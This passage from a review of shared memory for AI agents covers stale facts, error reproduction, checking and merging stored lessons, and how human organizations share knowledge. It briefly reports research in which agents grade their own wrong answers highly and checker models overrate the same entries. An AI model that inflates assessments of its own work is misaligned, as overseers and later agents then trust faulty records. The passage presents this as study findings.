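| Correct answers, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Deletion improved all three agents when the judge was reliable, but it made two of them worse when the judge was unreliable, probably because the judge's mistakes led the system to throw out good examples. But much of what the stores held was unnecessary. When the system also deleted entries that agents rarely retrieved, EHRAgent reached 42.9% with 248 stored runs, compared with 13.0% when the system kept all 2,411.

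### How a faulty rule can outlive its deletion

A faulty lesson can come back after someone deletes it. Suppose someone removes the note about waiting two minutes, but forty agents have already followed it. Their trajectories all show an agent that starts the database, waits two minutes and passes the tests. A model that later extracts lessons from these trajectories may well write the same rule again.

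Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this loop error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Deleting a rule leaves behind the trajectories of agents that followed it and any newer rules that a model derived from those trajectories. The error may not return, because agents may never retrieve those trajectories again, or a later check may reject a rule derived from them. But to be sure of removing the error, someone would also have to trace and remove the newer rules and correct or exclude the affected trajectories.

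The paper proposes a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and their outcomes but never lessons. When a new task arrives, the system chooses one of four ways to use the trajectories of similar tasks. It can show them to the agent as they are, or have a model turn them into action patterns, a general plan, or warnings based on failures. It chooses based on how well each option worked on similar tasks, counting a success as 1 and subtracting 0.05 if the option needed an extra call to the model. The system discards the guidance after the run. This weakens the feedback loop but doesn't eliminate it, because bad guidance can still influence the trajectory that the system keeps.

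Wang and colleagues compared the design with three others, which stored trajectories, lessons, or both. They ran each design with three openly available models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each system built up its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

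| Benchmark and model | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| WebShop, Llama-4-Scout | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
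| WebShop, Gemma-4-31B | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine settings, and both exceptions were with Gemma. On ScienceWorld, storing both trajectories and lessons scored about 2 points higher. On ALFWorld, an older method called Reflexion, in which agents write reflections on their own runs, scored 98.0%. Neither gap is large compared with the variation between repeated runs. Anti-Persistence averaged 9.3 model calls per task, about the same as the 9.5 for storing trajectories alone.

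The paper's title overstates its results. On average, agents did better with any kind of memory than with none, and only Llama on ScienceWorld with both kinds of memory fell below the no-memory baseline. However, the table shows that agents with trajectories usually did worse when they also had stored lessons.

A more direct comparison varied only whether the system kept the guidance it wrote for later tasks. Keeping it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's rate fell less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop.

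These losses don't prove that errors reproduce themselves, because a stored lesson can also hurt an agent by not fitting its task. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by flagging every lesson whose use coincided with a success rate at least 5 points lower. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since lessons about them would coincide with failure whether or not the lessons were wrong. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many lessons were in each group. It is plausible that errors reproduce this way, but nobody has yet shown how often they do.

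A single wrong rule may also do less harm than expected. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote two versions of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones, which is one task fewer than with no skills. Perhaps agents recovered because AppWorld shows them when their code fails. A wrong refund limit produces no such error, because the payment goes through.

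Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding all guidance also prevents agents from reusing reliable lessons. Agents would have to work out the ledger line again from trajectories in every session. Screening the lessons first gave mixed results. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 vet each lesson before storage raised the lessons-only system's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

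### Why searches return outdated facts

When a fact changes, a store often ends up with both versions. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured which one a search returns, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a politician's office or an athlete's team. For example, one entry lists the cyclist Peter Sagan's team as Bora-Hansgrohe, and a later one lists it as TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both entries equally well, because both contain his name and the question contains neither team's name.

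A standard similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time on the 468 facts set aside for testing. The store held about two versions of each fact, so the search did no better than picking one at random. A keyword search did slightly worse, at 59%. The system stored dates separately from the text of the entries, so search might do better on entries whose text includes the date.

Taking the two closest entries and putting the newer one first raised the share of searches with the current fact on top from 46% to 93%. But in 97% of cases, the five results that the agent received still included the old version, and a language model has to decide which version to use. One of the two models that Murshed tested gave fewer correct answers with the reordered results than with the original ones.

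The leftover version of an entry can greatly affect the accuracy of a model's answers. Murshed compared two systems that always returned the same top entry and differed only in the other entries they supplied. When the entries showed no dates, answer accuracy differed between the systems by 30 points for one model and 66 for the other. A test that checks only the top search result would rate the two systems as equal.

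Overwriting the old entry avoids the problem if the system can tell that two entries are about the same fact. When every entry used full names, a simple name match worked almost perfectly, and the search returned the current fact 97% of the time. When later entries used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, that rate fell to 17%. A more flexible match on spelling raised it to 71%. Agents writing about company rules would vary their wording even more, for instance by calling the refund limit an "approval threshold".

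Marking an entry as outdated is also useless if the search ignores the mark. Murshed found this problem in Graphiti, a memory system that marks old facts as invalid when newer ones arrive but ignores those marks in its default search.

### Changes that nobody announces

A new entry can make an old one obsolete without mentioning it. Suppose an agent notes that the billing company has moved its ledger to a cloud service. The note doesn't contradict the older advice to start the ledger database before the tests, but an agent that understands both should see that the advice probably no longer applies.

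Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested such cases with 400 invented conversation histories. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each case:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

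The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55% of the questions correctly with the conversation history in its context window, while GPT-5.4 handled 16%. When both statements concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognized the change 92% of the time if asked about it directly, but only 30% of the time if the question assumed the old fact. This is worrying for agents at work because tasks often assume old facts, as "Process these refunds under the €1,000 limit" would if the limit had changed.

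Four of the five existing memory systems in the study scored below 10%. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that scored 9% without any of them, so the model accounts for much of the failure. But LightMem, which scored highest at 18%, also had a problem with the memory itself. When it saved a new fact, it found the matching old entry 60% of the time but classified only 3% of those entries as needing an update, so it updated about 2% of the entries that had become obsolete. Later searches usually returned the new fact, but when a question mentioned the old fact, they ranked the old entry first in more than 80% of cases.

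Chao and colleagues built a system that decides, whenever a new entry is saved, which old entries it invalidates, including entries about related matters. With the same GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 68%. Most of the gain came from questions that mentioned the old fact. On ordinary requests, such as the one for a commute, it got 32% right in the simpler cases and 43% in the harder ones, less than Gemini got without the system. The test also covers a single user's life, so it doesn't measure how much harder the task is when the old and new facts in a store come from different people's agents.

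### Conflicts in a company's shared store

Less evidence comes from stores that companies use in production. *Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes one at Personize.ai, where Taheri works. It serves agents that research customers, write sales emails and provide support. The company built it partly because separate agents kept working from different information. In one of Taheri's examples, a support agent solves a customer's problem, and months later a renewal agent brings up the same problem in its sales pitch. In another, the legal department changes its data policy, but the change doesn't reach the 14 agents that have their own copies of the old one.

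The system handles outdated facts by halving an entry's weight in searches every 38 days. Taheri tested this on the production system with 30 invented pairs of facts, such as a customer's old and new cloud provider. The answer included the new fact in 25 cases. Ten of those answers gave only the new fact, and the other 15 also mentioned the old one as history, for example that the customer had "migrated from AWS to Google Cloud". One answer contained only the outdated fact.

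This result is much better than the one in *StaleBench*, but the test was also easier. Every outdated fact was at least 74 days old and every new one at most 57, so age alone always identified the right answer. In daily use, many old facts are still true, yet a customer's instruction never to phone them also loses half its weight every 38 days. A recent mistake also outranks an older correct entry.

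In the test, one fact also arrived well after the other. Taheri did not test what happens when several agents write about the same customer at once, which he calls a realistic scenario and an open problem. He also warns of silent errors, such as a customer database field that is wrong for three months before anyone notices. At the earlier example's rate of 12 affected runs a day, such an error would affect about 1,100 runs.

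## Checking, correcting and retiring stored entries

An error like that can last for months because nobody looks at an entry again once it is stored. A system can limit the damage by testing an entry before saving it, by checking it again when an agent reads it or a model merges it with others, and by removing it when it stops being useful. These steps all use computation, and most work far better when a program can tell whether a task succeeded.

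### Testing an entry before saving it

The most direct way to test a new entry is to repeat a task with it and compare the results. This could show that the two-minute wait in the billing note is unnecessary. The *COUNTERMEM* system (2026) evaluates the agent's original action and a corrected one from the same starting point, and saves the correction only if it improves the score.

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) uses a similar test for lessons. When an agent fails a training task, a "teacher", which can be the same model with different instructions, receives the correct answer and identifies the agent's mistake. A model then writes a short correction, and the agent repeats the task with only that correction to help it. If the agent fails again, the model rewrites the correction, up to three attempts in all. This produced a working correction for 88% of the failed tasks.

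A lesson can work when an agent repeats the original task and still fail on similar ones. *Hippo* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to list the software projects with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and advised returning "N/A" if no project qualified. With that lesson, agents answered "N/A" to three similar questions that did have matching projects, and failed all 24 attempts. Repeating the original task would not have exposed the problem, because "N/A" was correct there. A later version hid the answer from the model writing the lesson and left out lucky successes. Its lesson explained how to sort the user's projects by stars, and agents succeeded in all 24 attempts.

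Testing on other tasks gives better protection. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole skill library on separate validation tasks after each batch of changes and keeps the changes only if the score rises. On a spreadsheet benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44.3% of tasks with no skills and 56.5% with the full system. Without the validation test, it solved 42.5%, slightly less than with no skills.

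### When there is no outcome to test

Many entries don't come with a test. The usual substitute is to have a model read the entry and judge whether the evidence supports it.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 391 memories that models had written from conversations. The conversation history supported 313 of them but not the other 78. A typical unsupported memory joins two true facts in a way the history doesn't justify. For example, it might say that a user moved to Boston for a new job, when the user mentioned the move and the job but never said that one was the reason for the other.

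With the most thorough check, one of the models, Qwen3-30B, accepted 90.7% of the supported memories and 76.9% of the unsupported ones. It rejected about 29 supported memories along with 18 unsupported ones, so the share of unsupported memories fell only from 20% to 17%. Across the various checks, the three models accepted between 59% and 89% of unsupported memories. Showing them more of the history helped them recognize supported memories whose citations were incomplete, but did not reliably help them reject unsupported ones.

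Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, explain why having a model check stored entries helps so little. Agents tend to grade their own wrong answers highly, and later agents trust those answers. A checker can correct this only if its mistakes are largely independent of the agent's. In the paper's experiments, stronger models, models from other families and panels of models all tended to overrate the same entries as the agent.

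Running code provides a more independent check. Tests can miss bugs, but their results don't depend on whether a model finds its own argument convincing. The methods in this section therefore have their best results in programming and on benchmarks with automatic scoring.

Self-graded memory isn't always harmful. On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. It rose to 56.9% after Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the inflated grades without using the correct answers.

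### Linking each lesson to its source

If nobody can test a lesson in advance, the next agent can at least look at where it came from. Lee and colleagues built a system called WikiTrace for this purpose, after studying how memory makes agents fail. They collected 355 failures, under five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A model compared each failed run with a successful one and assigned a cause:

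| Cause of the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong entry | 70 |
| It applied a valid entry outside its scope | 41 |
| It misused a valid entry | 45 |
| It followed a valid entry although a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any entry | 171 |

Of the failures, 52% traced to an entry the agent had followed. One wrong entry came from ALFWorld's household tasks, where agents sometimes have to look at an object under a lamp. According to the entry, the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is next to it. An agent that followed this left a vase on the desk, declared the task done and failed. But in one of the runs the entry was based on, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

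In WikiTrace, a model reads each past run, explains why it succeeded or failed, and writes up to three lessons. Each lesson covers what to do and when it applies, and links to the explanation and the complete trajectory. The system never merges or edits lessons. A new agent starts with all the lessons in its context window and can open the linked files. It is instructed to open them when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

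Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks, including household tasks, science experiments and customer service. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran every condition three times. Besides the average score, they measured two rates:

gain = share of runs that succeed with memory, on tasks the agent usually fails without it

regression = share of runs that fail with memory, on tasks the agent usually solves without it

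"Usually" means that the agent solved the task in at least two of three runs without memory. An agent that solves a task two times out of three will fail it a third of the time even if memory has no effect. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the agent without memory three more times. It failed 9.7% of the time on tasks that had counted as solved, so a regression rate of 9.7% for a memory system is no worse than chance.

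| | No memory | Lessons without links | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Gain, in points above a rerun without memory | 0 | 27 | 35 |
| Regression | 9.7% (rerun) | 6.5% | 4.5% |

WikiTrace's regression rate is less than half the rate that chance alone produced in the control, so memory made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already do. In earlier work, Agent KB missed 15 questions that its baseline had answered correctly, but a second run of the baseline would also have missed some of them by chance.

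Most of the improvement came from the lessons, which added 7.5 points without any links. The remaining 3.2 points may not all come from the evidence, because only WikiTrace's agents had instructions to question the lessons. On the three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace's agents did better even in runs where they opened no evidence, and in those runs they reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from greater skepticism, which doesn't require links.

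Opening the evidence seems to have helped most after a failure. When the agent looked for a specific fact because an attempt had failed, it scored 17.3 points higher than an agent with the same lessons but no links. For routine checks, the difference was 3.4 points.

WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the same lessons without links, a modest increase given that it led to fewer failures. But each store held lessons from at most 54 runs, so all the lessons fit in the context window. A company's store would probably be too large for that and would need a search, which could miss the right lesson. Links also can't resolve questions that the original run left open, such as whether the two-minute wait was necessary.

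### Checking entries against the current code

WikiTrace's evidence shows what was true during an old run, which may have changed since. The memory system in GitHub's Copilot coding agents checks entries against the current state of the project (*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, January 2026).

When an agent discovers something useful, it saves the fact, the reason it matters, and citations to the lines of code that support it. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change notices that a version number appears in three files and must match in all of them. It saves this with the three locations. When another agent later starts work on the project, it receives the most recent memories, with instructions to open the cited lines before relying on any of them. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent saves a corrected version. If the code supports it, the agent can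 save the memory again to renew its date.

GitHub considered a separate service to remove duplicates and resolve conflicts in the background, but decided it would be too complex and expensive at its scale. Checking a memory takes only a few short file reads and, in GitHub's tests, added no significant delay.

GitHub tested the checks by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries, but doesn't give the number of cases. A citation that leads nowhere is the easiest kind of error to spot, so a memory that cites the right lines but misinterprets them would be a harder test.

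GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in customers' daily work. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For code review, 77% of the feedback on the agent's comments was positive with memory and 75% without. Both differences are highly statistically significant. These results are among the best evidence that shared memory helps outside benchmarks, although they come from the company that sells the product. They don't show how much the checks contributed, because GitHub didn't report results for memory without checks.

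*EA-Graph* (2026) ties each claim to the exact content that supports it. Checking only whether a cited file has changed takes less work than reading it, but is too crude. When *EA-Graph* tested such a rule on seven software projects, the rule flagged most of the program behaviors that an agent had previously verified. EA-Graph also has a separate label for claims that nobody can settle because the new content isn't available.

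Copilot's method suits facts that are visible in the code. It can't check the warning that a test suite takes 20 minutes, because there is no line of code to cite. The entry for Ana's refund limit could cite the company's policy document, but the check would be only as current as that document.

### Merging entries without losing what worked

Merging keeps a store small, but experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed that it easily removes the conditions under which a lesson is correct. SkillCommit merges skills only if the merged skill still works on every task that the original skills solved. Suppose one entry limits the refunds team to €500 and another limits managers to €5,000. A merged entry that limited everyone to €500 would fail on the manager's task, so SkillCommit would keep the originals.

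When a new correction arrives, SkillCommit searches for similar entries and has the agent try them on one another's tasks. If the entries work on those tasks, and a model judges that they use the same procedure, the model writes a merged skill. The agent then uses it to repeat all the original tasks. If any fail, the model gets up to two more attempts at writing the skill. If no version passes every task, the system can save a narrower skill for the tasks that did pass. Otherwise, it leaves the library unchanged. In one case, three versions passed five, six and four of seven tasks. The system saved the second version as a separate skill for the six tasks it passed and kept the older skill unchanged.

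He and Yang tested how much these steps matter on 45 questions about whether basketball teams' trades and contracts follow the league's rules. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 13 correctly without skills and 32 with SkillCommit. It answered 22 correctly when SkillCommit ran without the final test of the merged skills, and 19 when it ran without the check for compatible entries. On 100 questions about airline baggage fees and similar rules, SkillCommit and the older system ExpeL each corrected 24 errors, but ExpeL introduced 8 new ones and SkillCommit none.

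The comparison with ExpeL is not quite fair, because SkillCommit's teacher saw the correct answers. The experiments that removed steps from SkillCommit avoid this problem, and they support testing merged skills. But the guarantee covers only the tasks that the system repeats, and it requires a reliable way to score them.

For the basketball questions, SkillCommit reduced 61 corrections to 22 entries. Building this library took 7.7 million tokens, or about 350,000 per entry. A method that merged lessons without repeating the tasks used 2.2 million.

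### Version control across organizations

Testing a merged skill is harder when the tasks belong to different companies that can't share their data. Federated learning solves a similar problem for model weights by having each company train on its own data and then averaging the weight changes. *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to text, which makes it one of the closest text-based counterparts to Hinton's mechanism.

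The participants, called clients, share one skill document made up of named rules. In each round, several clients run tasks with the current version and propose a few edits, such as replacing one rule or adding another. Before anything leaves the client, a model removes private details and a second check looks for specific private values. A central server merges the edits into a candidate version, which every client scores on its own validation tasks. The server publishes the candidate only if its combined score is at least as high as the current version's.

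The experiments used ten clients, three models and three benchmarks. FedSkillGit beat clients that learned alone in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. It came close to a system that pooled all clients' data, with a median difference of 0.8 points. Lan and colleagues did not test the system without the publication rule, so these results don't show how much that rule helped.

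Because the rule uses a combined score, a new version can be published even if it makes the skill worse for one client. Scoring every candidate, a step that averaging numbers doesn't need, also requires many more evaluations as the group grows. Ten clients needed five rounds, or 50 evaluations, to reach the last improvement, while a hundred clients needed nine rounds, or 900 evaluations. Each evaluation covers a client's whole set of validation tasks.

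### Deciding which entries to retire

Even correct entries can lower an agent's success rate once there are too many. *Dynamic Agent Skills* cites an experiment with a system called AutoRefine on travel-planning tasks. When the researchers turned off regular pruning and merging, the library grew to 4.5 times its size, the share of the library that agents used fell from 71% to 8%, and the success rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

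The easiest rule to apply is to delete whatever agents don't use. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) removes a skill after five rounds in which no agent selected it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and the countdown can restart when an agent checks the memory and uses it. Such rules clear out old facts without anyone having to find them, but they also delete correct entries that agents rarely need. If agents need an entry at random times, once every 30 days on average, each gap between uses has a 39% chance of exceeding 28 days. Instructions for closing the year's accounts would be deleted long before the following year. VS Code's guide to Copilot's memory recommends moving stable and useful facts into project files that the team reviews, where they don't expire.

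SELM looks at results instead of age. Each skill has a usefulness score between 0 and 1, which the system updates after each batch of tasks:

new score = 0.6 × old score + 0.4 × average result on the tasks that used the skill

The search is more likely to retrieve skills with high scores, and the system retires a skill whose score falls below 0.05. A skill that starts at 0.5 and fails every time falls below that threshold after five updates. Each skill also has a separate confidence score. A model reviews the runs and votes for or against skills, and each vote raises or lowers a skill's confidence by one. The system retires a skill when its confidence falls to zero.

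On the spreadsheet benchmark, accuracy was 56.5% with the full system and 46.3% without the usefulness scores. SELM also keeps a list of retired skills and blocks their names from returning. Without this list, accuracy was 50.4%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the list matches only exact names, so the same bad advice can come back under a new name.

Like XferAgent's ratings, the usefulness score has no baseline, so a skill that lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 60% will end up with a score of about 0.6 and look fairly good. To detect the harm, the system also has to run tasks without the skill, as several methods reviewed in *Beyond Gain* (2026) do. These extra runs can double the computation needed to evaluate a skill, but they also identify skills that a newer model no longer needs. In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026),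 which studies agents whose weights also change, a skill that the model no longer needs can return if the model starts failing again, whereas a harmful one stays out. New skills can't be removed until there is enough evidence to judge them, so that a good skill isn't removed because of a few unlucky runs.

### Removing everything that came from a bad entry

Deleting one entry is often simple, but removing its content from the whole store is harder, because models write new memories from old ones. The owner of a project on GitHub can remove a Copilot memory for everyone who works on it, although if a user tells an agent to "forget" something, the agent only votes the memory down. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that one memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and that deleting an original message left the memories written from it in place. The software also copied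 the text of deleted memories into a history table.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing every entry that depends on a deleted one, and restoring each only after a repaired version passes a check. This requires a record of which entries each one was derived from. *Always-On Agents* points out that systems often destroy this record when they compress many sources into one summary. WikiTrace preserves part of it by linking each lesson to the run that produced it. To trace an error fully, a system would also have to record which lessons each run had read, though designs that discard lessons after use have less to trace.

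Even with complete records, the cleanup would not be easy. In the earlier example, 2.4% of runs followed a wrong entry. If a model writes each lesson from 50 runs chosen at random, about 70% of the lessons will draw on at least one affected run (1 − 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70). Most of those lessons may be sound, but someone would have to test them to find out.

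## Human organizations as a benchmark for sharing knowledge

People also fail to test lessons, forget to pass them on and follow outdated ones. Hinton's claim compares AI copies with people, so even an imperfect shared store supports the claim if it works better than the meetings, manuals and databases that organizations already use.

Human organizations may not set a very high standard for sharing knowledge. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) writes that he often found one unit of a company performing twice as well as a comparable unit, and in some cases ten times as well. Gaps that large suggest that many companies have a better way of working in one unit that they don't use in others.

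### Why good practices don't spread

Szulanski studied 122 attempts to move a practice from one part of a company to another, at eight companies including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The attempts involved 38 practices, such as software development procedures and a system in which employees appraise their managers, and each practice required many people to work together. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party, and received 271 replies in total.

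The replies gave him five measures of how difficult a transfer had been and nine possible causes. He analyzed them with canonical correlation, a method that chooses a weight for every variable so that the weighted sum of the causes follows the weighted sum of the difficulties as closely as possible. The two sums had a correlation of 0.87. These are the weights of the causes:

| Possible cause of difficulty | Weight |
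|---|---|
| The recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.54 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship between the two units | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The organization gives little support | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| The source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient lacks retentive capacity | −0.25 |

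Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize, take in and apply useful knowledge, and it depends mostly on what the recipient already knows. Causal ambiguity means nobody can say exactly why a practice works. A relationship between two units is arduous if they are distant and find it hard to communicate.

Szulanski concludes that units fail to learn from each other mostly because they don't know how to, and not because of poor motivation. Managers usually blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of anything "not invented here". His data support the first three rows of the table fairly well. The main analysis used only 87 replies because many people had skipped questions, but the same three causes were still the strongest when he dropped one measure and could use 142.

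The low weights for motivation are less convincing. Szulanski accepted only companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to do so. Motivation probably varied less among their staff than elsewhere, which would limit how much it could explain. He also acknowledges that the sample lacks transfers that companies abandoned, which may be the ones where nobody cared enough to continue.

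The negative weight in the last row means that units with a poor ability to retain new practices had less trouble, which seems odd. Szulanski suggests that units that are good at keeping routines also keep their old ones and must unlearn them first. He collected the replies only four to eight months after each unit started using its new practice, when the old routine was still recent.

### What pizza stores and shipyards learned and forgot

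Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, measured how learning spread by using cost data instead of questionnaires. They collected a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees of the same parent corporation. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience. Experience at one store also lowered costs at others with the same owner, but not at stores with different owners, although they made the same product. Shared memory stores for AI agents usually have a similar limit, because companies don't open them to competitors.

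The three researchers also found that the stores' knowledge faded quickly. The best-known evidence for such forgetting comes from an earlier study by Argote, Beckman and Epple, *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), about the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Shipyards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so they had apparently learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard had started, however, it no longer seemed to benefit from what the others were learning. Similarly, an agent that loads a memory file only at the start of a session misses anything other agents add to it later.

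Studies of this kind use a formula for a firm's stock of knowledge:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock in month t, q(t) is that month's output, which stands for new experience, and λ is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and K is its total output to date. If λ is 0.75, a yard that stops building ships has 0.75¹² of its stock left after a year, or about 3%. If the yard instead steadily builds one ship a month, its stock soon levels off just below the equivalent of four ships (1 / (1 − 0.75)).

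Later work casts serious doubt on a loss that fast. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes Hidalgo's summary, which puts the 1990 estimate at 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's later one at 3% to 6%. The table shows what these rates would mean for a yard that builds nothing for a year. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the cost of a ship falls by 20% each time the stock of knowledge doubles.

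| Loss per month | Half the stock gone after | Left after a year | Rise in cost per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | 204% |
| 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | 87% |
| 6% | 11 months | 48% | 27% |
| 3% | 23 months | 69% | 12% |
| 0% | never | 100% | 0% |

Hidalgo writes that on Thompson's figures a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only at the top of Thompson's range. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson used original records from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and writes that the true rate "may well be zero". The 3% figure is therefore calculated correctly, but it is based on a doubtful estimate.

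Learning is also hard to measure. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that accounting for the yards' investment in equipment changed estimates of how fast they learned, and that part of the productivity gain came from lowering the ships' quality. Similarly, an AI agent with memory may score higher because of a second attempt or a shortcut rather than because of what it stored.

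Aircraft factories provide better evidence that organizations forget. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that one manufacturer's costs did not fall steadily as its total output grew, as they should have if experience lasted forever. A model in which experience fades fit the data much better. Others suspect that disruption explains part of this pattern. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes work by two former McDonnell Douglas economists who compared the cost of airliners before and after strikes. During a strike the regular workers lose practice, but managers stay active on the production line, so the organization may forget less than its workers do.

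Company-level data can't separate what workers forget from what a company loses when they leave. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates the two using records of individual paramedics on ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Both made the ambulance companies perform worse, and staff turnover had twice the effect of fading skills. This result may not apply to other kinds of work, because speed matters a lot in ambulance work, paramedics leave often, and companies can't easily match the best paramedic to each patient. The 1990 shipyard study found no significant effect of turnover.

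### NASA's database of lessons

Ambulance companies mostly lose knowledge they never wrote down. NASA is a closer comparison for agents' memory stores, because it built a database to keep people from relearning old lessons.

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System went online in the mid-1990s. NASA required program and project managers to consult it and contribute to it. In September 1999, the agency lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which had cost $75 million to develop, because its navigation software used English units instead of metric ones. After that failure and the loss of a second Mars spacecraft, Congress asked its auditors to find out whether NASA was using its own experience.

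GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) went to all 192 program and project managers, and 115 replied. It found that 27% had never heard of NASA's lessons learned database. About 45% reported that their project had searched it at least once in the past two years, and 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it. In those two years, 23% had submitted a lesson.

The managers learned mostly from experience close to them. About 90% considered themselves very knowledgeable about lessons from their own program, compared with 15% for other programs at the same NASA center and none for other centers. They named engineering reviews, project briefings and informal talks with colleagues as their main sources.

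The full report, GAO's *NASA* (2002), gives several reasons why so few managers used the database:

- The search was poor. More than 900 lessons covered so many subjects that managers struggled to find the few "jewels" among the irrelevant ones. One official said that reviewing the whole database took about two weeks.
- Nobody checked old entries. Reviewers screened a lesson before it went in, but afterwards it stayed indefinitely, whether or not it was still correct.
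- Managers had no time. Writing a useful lesson took effort, and project schedules left no room for it.
- Admitting a mistake felt dangerous. Several managers feared that a lesson about a failure would make them look like bad project managers.

Fifty-eight percent of the managers said NASA's systems rarely gave them the right lesson at the right time. When GAO asked the managers about improvements, their first choice was mentoring.

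NASA agreed with most of the criticism and later improved the search. Ten years after the first report, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that little else had changed. The investigators surveyed the managers of 28 missions launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it, but only six described it as useful, and one who found nothing helpful in it was glad to have "checked this box".

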